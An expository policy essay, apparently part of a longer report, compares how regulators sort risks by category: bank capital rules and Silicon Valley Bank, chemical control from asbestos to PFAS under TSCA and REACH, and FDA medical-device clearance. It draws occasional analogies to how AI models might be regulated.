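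The leverage ratio divides a bank's core capital by its total exposures without weighting them for risk. The international minimum is 3%. A bank that holds only 300 million of government bonds needs no capital under the risk weights, but 9 million under the leverage ratio. A bank that holds 300 million of company loans already needs 24 million under the risk weights, so the leverage ratio doesn't raise its requirement. The leverage ratio matters mainly for banks whose assets the rules treat as safe, where the zero weights and the models that underestimate risk do the most harm.

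It would be a poor rule on its own, because both banks would then need 9 million in capital, and the one with government bonds could increase its profits by swapping them for shaky loans. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision preferred risk weights in 1988 partly because they do not discourage banks from holding safe assets.

Banks can also get around a leverage ratio by moving assets off their balance sheets. American banks already faced a leverage test before the crisis, and many avoided it for their conduits by selling "expected loss notes" to outsiders. The buyers took on only the average loss that past data predicted, and the notes amounted to about 0.1% of a conduit's assets, but selling them allowed a bank to take the whole conduit off its balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues report that Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper this way and kept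 less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates the requirement with both its models and the standard approach, and must hold at least 72.5% of the standard figure. If the standard approach gives 8 million and the bank's model gives 4 million, the bank needs 5.8 million. A bank can still lower its requirement by underestimating risk, but only until it reaches the floor. An understatement as large as the one in Germany, 12.5% to 17.5% of required capital, could occur without reaching it.

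The floor also depends on the standard approach, which still sorts loans largely by type. Regulators therefore use categories they know are crude to check measurements they know are biased. This can work if the two are wrong in different cases.

The EU began phasing in the output floor in 2025, and the floor is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The United States has moved more slowly. A 2023 proposal included a floor of 72.5%, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), but banks fought the proposal and the regulators replaced it in March 2026. The new version, as RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) summarises it, removes internal models for credit risk, so a floor would have much less to limit. The law firm Debevoise (2026) reports that the regulators expect this version, together with changes to their stress tests, to reduce capital requirements modestly. The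 Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

American regulators have already loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks. A rule that takes effect in 2026 caps the requirement for these banks' deposit-taking subsidiaries at 4%, down from 6%, and sets it for their parent companies at 3% plus half of a surcharge based on their importance to the financial system. Particle.news' *U.S. Regulators Finalize eSLR Recalibration for Big Banks, Effective 2026* describes the effect on the subsidiaries as a steep cut. Supporters argued that the old ratio had discouraged banks from holding government bonds, the same objection the Basel Committee raised in 1988.

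### Size thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

American regulators also sort banks by size. A size threshold is much like a compute threshold for AI models. Any bank can cross it, whatever its loans are for, and officials can check it against a single published figure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, banks with more than $100 billion of assets fall into four categories based on size and importance to the financial system. Category I contains the eight most important banks, and Category IV has the lightest rules.

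Silicon Valley Bank was in Category IV. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion of assets, and the Federal Reserve adopted the four categories a year later. The bank then grew from about $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021, which was still below the threshold.

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds with government backing. Borrowers were almost certain to repay these bonds, so their risk weights were low or zero. But long-term bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose sharply in 2022. As a Category IV bank, it did not have to subtract such losses from its capital until it sold the bonds. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the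 day after that.

Two days later the government guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared that the panic would spread. The bank had fallen below the size threshold for the strictest rules, but the government treated its failure as a danger to the whole system. The bank had not hidden its size or kept it artificially low. The threshold was a bad proxy for the harm the bank could do, because it did not reflect how fast customers might leave or how much a rise in interest rates would cost.

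A lower threshold would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Stricter rules would have made the bank subtract from its capital any losses on bonds it was prepared to sell. But most of its losses, about $15 billion, were on bonds it had promised to hold to maturity, and even the largest banks can leave those losses out. The bank's leverage ratio would not have revealed the problem either. It was about 8%, far above the minimum, because it measures how much a bank has borrowed, not the risk that its assets will lose value.

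The weights also did not cover interest-rate risk. In 1988 the Basel Committee wrote that this risk needed further study, and it allowed countries to put a small weight on government bonds in the meantime. A weight of 10% would have required 0.8 million of capital for every 100 million of bonds, much too little for a bank whose long-term bonds had lost more than a tenth of their value.

According to Simpson Thacher, the American proposal of March 2026 would make all banks with at least $100 billion of assets count losses on bonds that they are prepared to sell, phased in over five years. Unlike the 2023 proposal, it would not apply the supplementary leverage ratio to Category IV banks. The Federal Reserve is also considering whether to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).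 Adjusting for inflation would stop banks from crossing a threshold merely because prices had risen, but it would make no difference to a bank with $90 billion of assets that had made the same bet on interest rates as Silicon Valley Bank.

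## What happened when chemicals were controlled by list?

Banks designed the 364-day credit line to fit a cutoff in the Basel rules. Chemical companies can do something similar, because a ban usually names one substance and chemists can often make a close relative that does the same job. An American law of 1976 required officials to build a case against each substance, while an EU law of 2006 requires companies to supply data on a substance's properties before they sell it.

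### Old and new chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. When the EPA began to review new chemicals in 1979, 62,000 others were already on the market, and companies could go on selling them without showing that they were safe. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that by 1994 the agency had reviewed the roughly 10,000 chemicals that came later. Age was a poor proxy for safety, because a chemical that had been on sale for decades might be harmless or might cause cancers that nobody had traced to it.

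A company that wanted to make or import a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days beforehand and describe the chemical's structure and expected uses, but did not have to test it first. By the agency's estimate, only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, so its staff mostly compared each new chemical's structure with those of chemicals they knew more about.

The EPA could demand tests of an existing chemical only if it first found that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people came into contact with it. The agency often needed data to make either finding. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2005) quotes GAO's count that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. The EPA had reviewed only about 2% of them internally.

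Companies also had a reason not to test their chemicals. They had to report any data that suggested a substantial risk, but a company that ran no tests had nothing to report, so officials still knew less than companies did. Some companies did run tests but didn't report the results. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings.

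### The asbestos ban

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* explains that the act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban.

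The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, when it should have examined milder measures such as warning labels and shown why each would leave too much risk. They also thought some of the bans were poor value. By the agency's estimates, banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would have cost about $250 million and prevented fewer than ten deaths. And the EPA had not properly evaluated what people would use instead. Builders might have switched to PVC pipes, which are made from vinyl chloride, another cause of cancer.

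The court left the ban in force for future uses of asbestos and for products already off the market, but products still being sold stayed legal.

In 2009 GAO reported that the EPA had regulated only five existing chemicals since 1976. EPA officials had told GAO in 2006 that the legal standard was so high that it generally discouraged them from trying to regulate chemicals. The low count does not prove that dangerous chemicals stayed on sale, since companies withdrew some voluntarily. But if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it had little chance of banning a chemical whose effects were less well known.

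### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote the act in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first finding a risk, and it must decide on every new chemical before anyone sells it. It must also evaluate existing chemicals by set deadlines. It ignores costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable and considers them only when choosing a remedy, which no longer has to be the least burdensome one. In March 2024 the agency used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies were still known to import.

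The EPA needs staff to use these powers, and it has missed most of its deadlines since 2016, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* found that the agency met the 90-day deadline for new chemicals less than 10% of the time. For existing chemicals, the reformed act requires the EPA to have at least 20 full evaluations under way at any time and allows about three years for each. GAO put the number of chemicals in active commerce at more than 40,000, so evaluating them all at a rate of 20 every three years would take 6,000 years. The agency can set aside those that look harmless, but even if only one in twenty needed a full evaluation, the work would take 300 years.

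The reform also introduced a kind of use category. The EPA evaluates a chemical under its "conditions of use", the uses that are intended, known or reasonably foreseeable. The agency at first left out asbestos already installed in buildings, on the grounds that nobody was selling it for that purpose any more, although a worker who knocks down an old wall still breathes in the fibres. In 2019 a court ordered the agency to include such uses.

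### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

*The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* describes regrettable substitution as replacing a toxic chemical with an unassessed one that later turns out to be toxic too. The usual example is bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in hard plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. BPA can imitate the hormone oestrogen. Several governments banned it from baby bottles around 2010, and manufacturers began to label products "BPA-free".

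Many of them had switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), which are very similar in structure to BPA. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of the two substitutes. Most of those that examined hormonal activity found a potency of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* gives average figures from this research and the results of an American study of how many people carry each chemical.

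| Chemical | Average oestrogenic potency compared with BPA | Share of urine samples containing it |
|---|---|---|
| BPA | 1 | 96% |
| BPS | 0.32 | 89% |
| BPF | 1.07 | 67% |

Judging by the potency figures, BPF was no improvement on BPA, while BPS might have been a partial one. If people absorbed as much BPS as they had BPA, its effect on oestrogen receptors would be about a third as strong. But 25 of the 32 studies used only cells or tissue in a laboratory, and oestrogen is only one concern. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* concluded that BPS was probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system, but less likely to promote one type of breast cancer.

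EU officials listed BPA as a hormone disruptor in 2017 and restricted it in till receipts from 2020, but they did not list BPS until 2023. For those six years, a shop could replace BPA with BPS, an unlisted chemical that most of the evidence suggested was comparable.

In December 2024 the EU adopted a better rule for food packaging, which bans BPA and any other bisphenol that officials have classified as seriously hazardous in certain ways, such as disrupting hormones. Because the ban depends on both chemical structure and hazard, it leaves harmless bisphenols legal, but it also allows harmful ones until someone has studied them and officials have classified them.

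### From PFOA to GenX

PFOA belongs to a large family called per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which repel water and grease and withstand great heat. Newspapers call them "forever chemicals" because their strong carbon-fluorine bonds keep them from breaking down easily. By 2012 a panel of scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, among people who lived near a DuPont plant in West Virginia. Eight companies had already promised the EPA to phase out PFOA by 2015.

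DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, a shorter molecule with six carbon atoms instead of eight. GenX did go through the EPA's review of new chemicals, and in 2009 the agency allowed production on condition that the company capture 99% of what its factories would otherwise release.

In 2017 a local newspaper reported GenX in the drinking water of Wilmington, North Carolina. The city takes its water from a river, downstream of a plant that DuPont had transferred to its spin-off Chemours. Researchers had measured an average of 631 nanograms per litre in the river, whereas the limit the EPA set for drinking water in 2024 was 10. (The agency announced in 2025 that it intended to withdraw this limit.) Chemours explained that the GenX came from a different production line, which had been releasing it as an unwanted by-product since about 1980. The 2009 conditions applied only to GenX made for sale, so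 the legal treatment of the same molecule depended on whether the company had meant to make it.

It is less clear whether GenX is as bad as PFOA. In 2021 the EPA estimated that a person could safely take in 3 nanograms of GenX per kilogram of body weight a day. Its figure for PFOA at the time was 20, which made GenX look nearly seven times more toxic. By 2024 the agency had cut the PFOA figure to 0.03 because scientists had learned more about PFOA, and GenX now looked a hundred times less toxic. GenX also seems to leave the human body in days, whereas PFOA takes years. Both remain in the environment for a very long time.

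It is hard to say whether companies made these substitutions to avoid the rules or because they mistakenly believed the new chemicals were safer, since a maker of till rolls would have bought BPS in either case. Officials do not need to know the motive, however, because assessing closely related chemicals together would address both cases.

### How REACH sorts by property

The EU's main chemicals law, called REACH, took effect in 2007. Its central principle, "no data, no market," means that a company must register a substance, with information about its properties, before making or importing a tonne or more a year. REACH gave no permanent exemption to chemicals that companies were already selling. Companies had until 2018 to register them, and by then they had registered more than 21,000 substances.

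Officials use the data to find substances of very high concern, which they can restrict or allow only for approved uses. Some substances qualify because they cause cancer or damage fertility, and others because of how long they last and where they end up. The main thresholds are numerical.

| Property | Ordinary threshold | Threshold for "very" |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Half-life above 40 days in fresh water or 120 days in soil | Above 60 days in water or 180 days in soil |
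| Bioaccumulative | Over 2,000 times as concentrated in aquatic animals as in the water | Over 5,000 times |
| Toxic | Long-term harm to aquatic life below 0.01 milligrams per litre, or certain serious effects on human health | None |

A substance qualifies if it meets all three ordinary thresholds. It also qualifies if it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic.

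The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a factory releases a kilogram of a chemical into a lake every day. The amount in the lake rises until as much breaks down each day as the factory adds:

Final amount = daily release × half-life ÷ 0.69

The amount levels off at about 58 kilograms if the chemical's half-life is 40 days, but approaches 5,300 kilograms if it is ten years. In the second case, if the factory closes the day scientists discover that the chemical is toxic, half of what has accumulated will still be there ten years later. REACH therefore lets officials act on persistence and accumulation before they have evidence of harm.

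PFOA exposed a flaw in these thresholds. Scientists had designed the test for bioaccumulation around older pollutants that dissolve in fat, and they usually ran it on fish. PFOA attaches to proteins instead, and fish get rid of it quickly. It scores below 10 on a test with a threshold of 2,000, although it stays in human blood for years. EU officials still classified it as bioaccumulative in 2013, because REACH also lets them weigh other evidence. They listed GenX in 2019 under a general clause for substances of equivalent concern. If REACH had relied only on numerical thresholds, officials could have missed both chemicals, even though the law was meant to identify chemicals like them.

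### Tonnage, intermediates and polymers

REACH also has categories, and they leave gaps. The data a company must supply depends on how much of a substance it makes or imports each year. Below one tonne, it does not have to register the substance. From 10 tonnes, it must assess the substance's safety, including whether it persists in the environment. Some long-term animal studies and tests of accumulation in fish normally start at 100 tonnes, and the fullest set of tests starts at 1,000.

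Tonnage is a proxy for how much of a substance reaches people and wildlife, but the law counts it separately for each company. If twelve companies each import 0.9 tonnes of a chemical, 10.8 tonnes enter the EU and nobody has to register it. A single importer of the same 10.8 tonnes would have to produce a safety assessment.

Another gap is for intermediates, which factories make in order to turn them into other substances. REACH requires much less data on them if the factory keeps them strictly contained, and companies can use them without the approval it requires for some hazardous substances. This is a use category within a law about properties, and companies have argued over its limits. In 2017 producers of acrylamide, which causes cancer in animals, told the EU's Court of Justice that it was an intermediate even when builders injected it into the ground, where it hardens into a seal.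 The court rejected a narrower definition of intermediates, under which making another substance must be the main aim of the process. The producers still lost, because officials can list a substance as hazardous for its properties, whatever its use.

Polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration, although companies must generally register the ingredients used to make them. Legislators assumed that most polymers are too large to enter living cells. But a polymer's size is a poor guide to what a factory releases while making it, and PFOA became a pollutant partly because companies used it to make a polymer.

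There is little direct evidence that companies split their imports or mislabel products to use these gaps. The data needed to check, such as each firm's exact tonnage, are often confidential. Poor paperwork is much better documented. In 2018, German government agencies reported that about a third of the files they checked on the highest-volume chemicals lacked required information. The EU has since raised the share of registrations that its chemicals agency must check from 5% to 20%.

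The EU's "no data, no market" principle has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026). EU law has not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS. Restricting a single one takes five years on average, and companies often replace it with another PFAS. A third of the 27 member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025, so a better list would not have helped much in those countries.

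### Restricting PFAS as one group

Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed in January 2023 to restrict all PFAS as a group. The proposal uses an OECD structural definition, which broadly covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of certain types. More than 10,000 substances meet this definition, and the law firm CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* puts the number at around 14,000. Because the restriction would cover the whole group, a company could no longer avoid it by switching to a similar molecule with two fewer carbon atoms.

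Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency have examined the proposal. The risk committee, which finished in March 2026, wants a nearly complete ban after 18 months, with few exceptions for particular uses beyond protective equipment. The economic committee's draft opinion supported more exceptions, where the costs of a ban would outweigh its benefits. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, more than five years after the process formally began. According to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), the committee backs new legislation, planned for early 2027. As of December 2026, the group restriction is still a proposal.

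Critics object that the definition covers substances with very different hazards. Fluoropolymers, such as the non-stick coating on a pan, are large, stable molecules, and evidence that they spread through the environment or build up in animals is limited. Some fluorinated gases used in refrigeration have low toxicity. White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) explains that the risk committee accepted both points but did not exclude these substances, because making and disposing of fluoropolymers releases other PFAS, and the gases are very persistent and travel far. The committee also refused to exclude some PFAS that the five countries considered fully degradable, because it found too little evidence that they were.

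The group is therefore too broad if the aim is to ban toxic substances, but much less so if the aim is to stop very persistent ones from accumulating. The choice between these aims is political, and chemists cannot settle it with more measurements.

A broad structural rule also brings back use categories as exceptions. Once the ban covers nearly every PFAS, companies argue about whether to exempt medical devices, spare parts or semiconductor factories. The countries proposed many such exceptions, most lasting five or twelve years after the first 18 months. White & Case reports that the economic committee thought these periods rather arbitrary. So officials who began with a molecule's properties have had to spend years studying its uses. This approach at least keeps a forgotten use banned, when a list of restrictions would have left it unregulated.

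The restriction would also depend on measuring very small amounts of PFAS. The proposed limit for any single PFAS in a product is 25 parts per billion, and the risk committee warned that laboratories may not yet be able to detect some PFAS at that level.

Restricting all PFAS as a group has been slow. The European Court of Auditors found that officials had started no other new procedures to restrict PFAS at EU level since the group proposal. Work already under way has continued. Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026) reports that the EU has added a subgroup of acids with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent pollutants. PFOA, which has eight carbon atoms, is the next shorter acid in the same series.

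Other group bans have fared worse. The EU had also planned to act against whole families of flame retardants and bisphenols, but nearly two-thirds of the plan's 22 files were effectively frozen, according to a review reported in EEB's *Europe’s bold chemical safety drive is on ice*. EEB, which campaigns for stricter rules, wrote the review with another environmental organisation.

### Hazard or risk?

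Much of the dispute over PFAS is about whether the law should respond to hazard or to risk. In chemical regulation, hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm. Risk also depends on exposure, which is how much of the substance reaches people or wildlife. Acid in a sealed car battery is as hazardous as acid spilled on a kitchen floor, but it poses much less risk.

Manufacturers usually prefer rules based on risk. A surgeon may repair an artery with a fluoropolymer tube, which releases very little PFAS and may keep the patient alive. A ban on the whole group would do more harm than good if it forced the surgeon to use something worse. Rules based on hazard can also penalise the chemicals that scientists have studied most. Many studies of BPA had alarming results, while BPS seemed safe partly because few people had examined it.

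Environmental groups reply that officials rarely know the level of exposure. They would have to trace a chemical through factories, products, rubbish tips and rivers, then repeat the work for its replacement. A finding of low exposure also goes out of date if the chemical is very persistent, because the amount in the environment keeps growing. The risk committee accepted this argument for PFAS. It treats them as substances without a reliably safe level of exposure, so it uses emissions as a proxy for risk.

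Delaying controls can be expensive. *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050* (Weizman, 2026) reports on a study for the European Commission, which estimated that PFAS pollution would cost Europe €440 billion or more by mid-century. That figure does not justify banning every PFAS, because it leaves out what society would lose without them.

The 1976 American act based its rules on risk, but it also put the burden of proof on the regulator, so its record is not clear evidence against risk-based rules. If the act had required companies to show that exposure was low before selling a chemical, it would still have been based on risk, but the EPA would not have needed permission to ask for data. Who had to produce the evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the evidence was about hazard or risk.

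AI legislators face a similar choice. An AI system's capability is like a chemical's hazard, and its use largely determines who is exposed. The CV screener and the writing aid use the same model, so they share much of the same hazard, but they expose different people to it.

### Testing a molecule and testing a model

A molecule's structure is fixed, so PFOA made in 1951 is identical to PFOA made today, and a toxicologist can test a few grams and apply the results to every tonne. Laboratories in many countries follow the same published methods and accept one another's results. Agencies can still arrive at very different safety limits. In 2023 the EU's food safety authority set the safe daily intake of BPA at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, while Germany's risk assessment institute proposed 200 nanograms.

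An AI system is harder to test than a chemical because its behavior is less fixed. A chemical's effects also depend on dose and on what people mix it with, but nobody can update its molecules after it has been released. An AI provider can retrain a model and sell it under the same name. A customer can connect the system to a bank account or a laboratory robot, and a user may find a prompt that makes it do something no tester saw.

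Chemists can also tell from a formula whether a substance is a PFAS, but nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights what it can do. Training compute is easier to count, but it describes how a developer made the model, much as tonnage describes how much of a chemical a factory produces.

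## What happened when medical devices were judged by intended use?

American medical-device law depends heavily on what a manufacturer says its product is for, just as the EU AI Act depends heavily on a provider's intended purpose. The American system has been running since 1976, so it has a long record of products that went wrong, including artificial hips and surgical mesh. Regulators now have to apply the same rules to software and chatbots.

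### Three classes and two routes to market

Until 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally did not review devices before they went on sale. Congress then created three classes of devices. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the FDA commissioned, explains how the classes work.

| Class | Examples | Reason for the class | Usual review before sale |
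|---|---|---|---|
| I | Toothbrushes, tongue depressors | General rules for all devices are enough | None |
| II | Powered wheelchairs, infusion pumps | General rules are not enough, but officials know which extra measures would be | 510(k) clearance |
| III | Implantable pacemakers | The device supports life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and officials know too little to rely on extra measures | Premarket approval |

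These classes take account of properties as well as use. Officials consider whether a device keeps someone alive or stays in the body, and they can put a device in class III, the strictest, because too little is known about it. A new device that resembles nothing on the market also goes into class III by default, until officials decide otherwise. An AI system, by contrast, stays out of Annex III if its use isn't listed there.

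Premarket approval, the more demanding route, requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which normally takes a clinical trial. For 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new technology is as safe and effective as the old and raises no different questions of safety.

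In 2011, about two-thirds of devices entering the market were exempt from review, a third came through 510(k), and only 1% came through premarket approval. Manufacturers have a reason to argue that a new product resembles an older one, because otherwise they may have to pay for a clinical trial.

### How chains of equivalence drift

In 1990 Congress allowed manufacturers to use predicates that had themselves reached the market through 510(k). A device could then be cleared through a chain of equivalent devices leading back to one sold before 1976. Officials had sorted those earlier products into classes by type, without testing each one for safety. The Institute of Medicine therefore concluded that clearance establishes only that a device is as safe as its predicate, not that it is safe.

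Small differences can also add up along the chain. Suppose each new version of an implant fails 10% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for laboratory tests to detect. After seven generations the failure rate has almost doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Comparing each version with the original would have revealed the increase.

Manufacturers can cite several predicates for one device, and the FDA has often interpreted "intended use" loosely. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes how the FDA has, as a result, cleared significantly altered and even novel devices as equivalents of established ones.

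### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns in a metal cup. Surgeons hoped these hips would wear more slowly and dislocate less often, and implanted more than a million worldwide, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*.

The FDA cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat operations at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients had needed one within five years, compared with about 3% for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and in the rest of the world in 2010.

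Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades, including 52 different components for the socket alone. The intended use had hardly changed, since every device replaced part of a hip. A category that wide did not help anyone notice that the materials and shape had changed.

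Laboratory tests did not make up for the missing trial. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that when manufacturers later examined more than 2,000 failed implants, the parts had worn more than the tests before clearance had predicted.

These hips were in class III all along, so the classification was not to blame. But the 1976 law let older types of class III device use the 510(k) route temporarily, until the FDA moved them to a lower class or issued an order requiring premarket approval. In 1990, Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing this work. The GAO found that the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions through the 510(k) route between 2003 and 2007, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use that route.

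The order for metal-on-metal total hips came in February 2016, 26 years after Congress had asked for a schedule. No approved total hip of this kind is on the American market today. Two metal-on-metal implants that resurface the joint instead of replacing all of it are approved, so metal against metal can be acceptable, but each design has to be tested in patients.

### Surgical mesh

Surgeons use mesh to support weakened tissue, for example in a hernia. In the 1990s manufacturers also began to sell it for the pelvic floor. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* recounts that the first of these products, the ProteGen sling, used a hernia mesh called Mersilene as its predicate, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. ProteGen's manufacturer withdrew it after complications, but by then it had become a predicate for other pelvic meshes.

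*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. Nearly all the meshes in the network descended from six products on sale before 1976, and one of them, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Of the 74 new meshes whose predicates were on record, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or materials.

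A mesh descended from a recalled one does not necessarily have the same flaw. Its manufacturer may have cited the old mesh for its weave and replaced the coating that caused the trouble. But the FDA publishes only a device's immediate predicates, so a surgeon who wanted to check would have to trace the earlier ones. Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the public files of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants.

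The FDA first warned about complications from pelvic mesh in 2008. Surgeons implanted some of this mesh through the vagina to repair pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs slip out of place. In January 2016 the FDA moved mesh for that use from class II to class III, and manufacturers then had to submit clinical evidence. In April 2019 the FDA rejected the last applications and ordered the products off the market.

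Boston Scientific (2019), one of the two remaining manufacturers, objected that the order would severely limit women's treatment options. The company's trials later found that its meshes were about as safe and effective after three years as repairs with the patient's own tissue. The FDA did not change its decision. Its advisers had wanted mesh to work better than those repairs because mesh, unlike a patient's own tissue, can wear through the vaginal wall.

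Under the new rule, mesh that surgeons insert through the abdomen to treat the same condition stayed in class II, as did slings for incontinence. Later trials found that a newer type of sling did as well as the established one. The materials are similar, but the risk depends on where in the body the mesh goes and how the surgeon puts it there. A finer use category would have helped, because the FDA's mistake was to accept hernia repair and pelvic repair as the same use.

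### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the FDA's 510(k) process could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as it relied on equivalence to earlier devices. It advised against spending more money on improving the process and recommended that Congress replace it once the FDA had enough information to design a better one.

The institute did not think unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis. It counted doctors' years of experience with older class II devices as some evidence in the devices' favour, though it found that reports of problems after sale were too poor to measure how safe devices were. FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that the FDA and the industry both disagreed with the recommendation. 510(k) is still the main route to market for devices that need a review.

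### Recalls by route

Critics of 510(k) often cite a count of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009. Of 113 recalls, 80 (71%) involved devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k). But nearly all reviewed devices take the 510(k) route, so it would account for most recalls even if it were safer than the alternative.

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, avoided this problem by following every device that entered the market through either route from 2008 to 2017. They expected 510(k) devices to be riskier, but found they were less risky.

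| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the most serious reasons | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Dubin and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for each device's time on the market, devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, and 7.3 times as likely to face a recall of the most serious kind.

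Devices go through premarket approval because they are already risky, and the FDA often requires manufacturers to keep studying them after approval, which reveals more faults. Their recalls therefore don't mean that clinical trials make devices dangerous. The database also counts devices differently depending on the route. A significant change to a 510(k) device usually produces a new entry, while a change to an approved device is a supplement to the old entry. One approved device can accumulate dozens of supplements, and a recall of any version counts against the original.

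The difference in recall rates cannot show how much safety a fuller review adds, because the same device never goes through both routes. The German bank study could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower.

Premarket approval has weaknesses of its own. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% of them had had a serious recall, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, but the main trials had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. A trial of that length could easily have missed the problems with the ASR XL.

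Mooghali and colleagues found that 23.3% of devices that support or sustain life, a characteristic the law already uses, had a recall of the most serious kind, compared with 4.5% of other devices. Most of the other characteristics they examined did not predict recalls. The difference is a point in favour of sorting by properties, though doctors and officials probably also watch life-supporting devices more closely.

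Devices also change after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Companies may simply make more changes to devices that keep having problems, but even then, a trial of a device's first version is weaker evidence about its twentieth.

### Recalled predecessors

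Comparing 510(k) devices with one another avoids the differences between the two routes. Two studies published in January 2023 examined whether devices with recalled predicates did worse.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a recall of the most serious kind between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with the same kind of recall. They also found that devices that had used a recalled device as a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as matched devices that had not.

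The larger study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, led by Alexander Everhart, used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Of these devices, 11.4% had a moderate or serious recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall risk 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none.

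Neither study can establish that the predicate caused the later recall. A company that makes ventilators will probably use its last ventilator as the predicate for the next one, and ventilators may have many recalls because they are complicated and patients die when the machines stop. Comparing matched devices reduces this problem but may not remove it.

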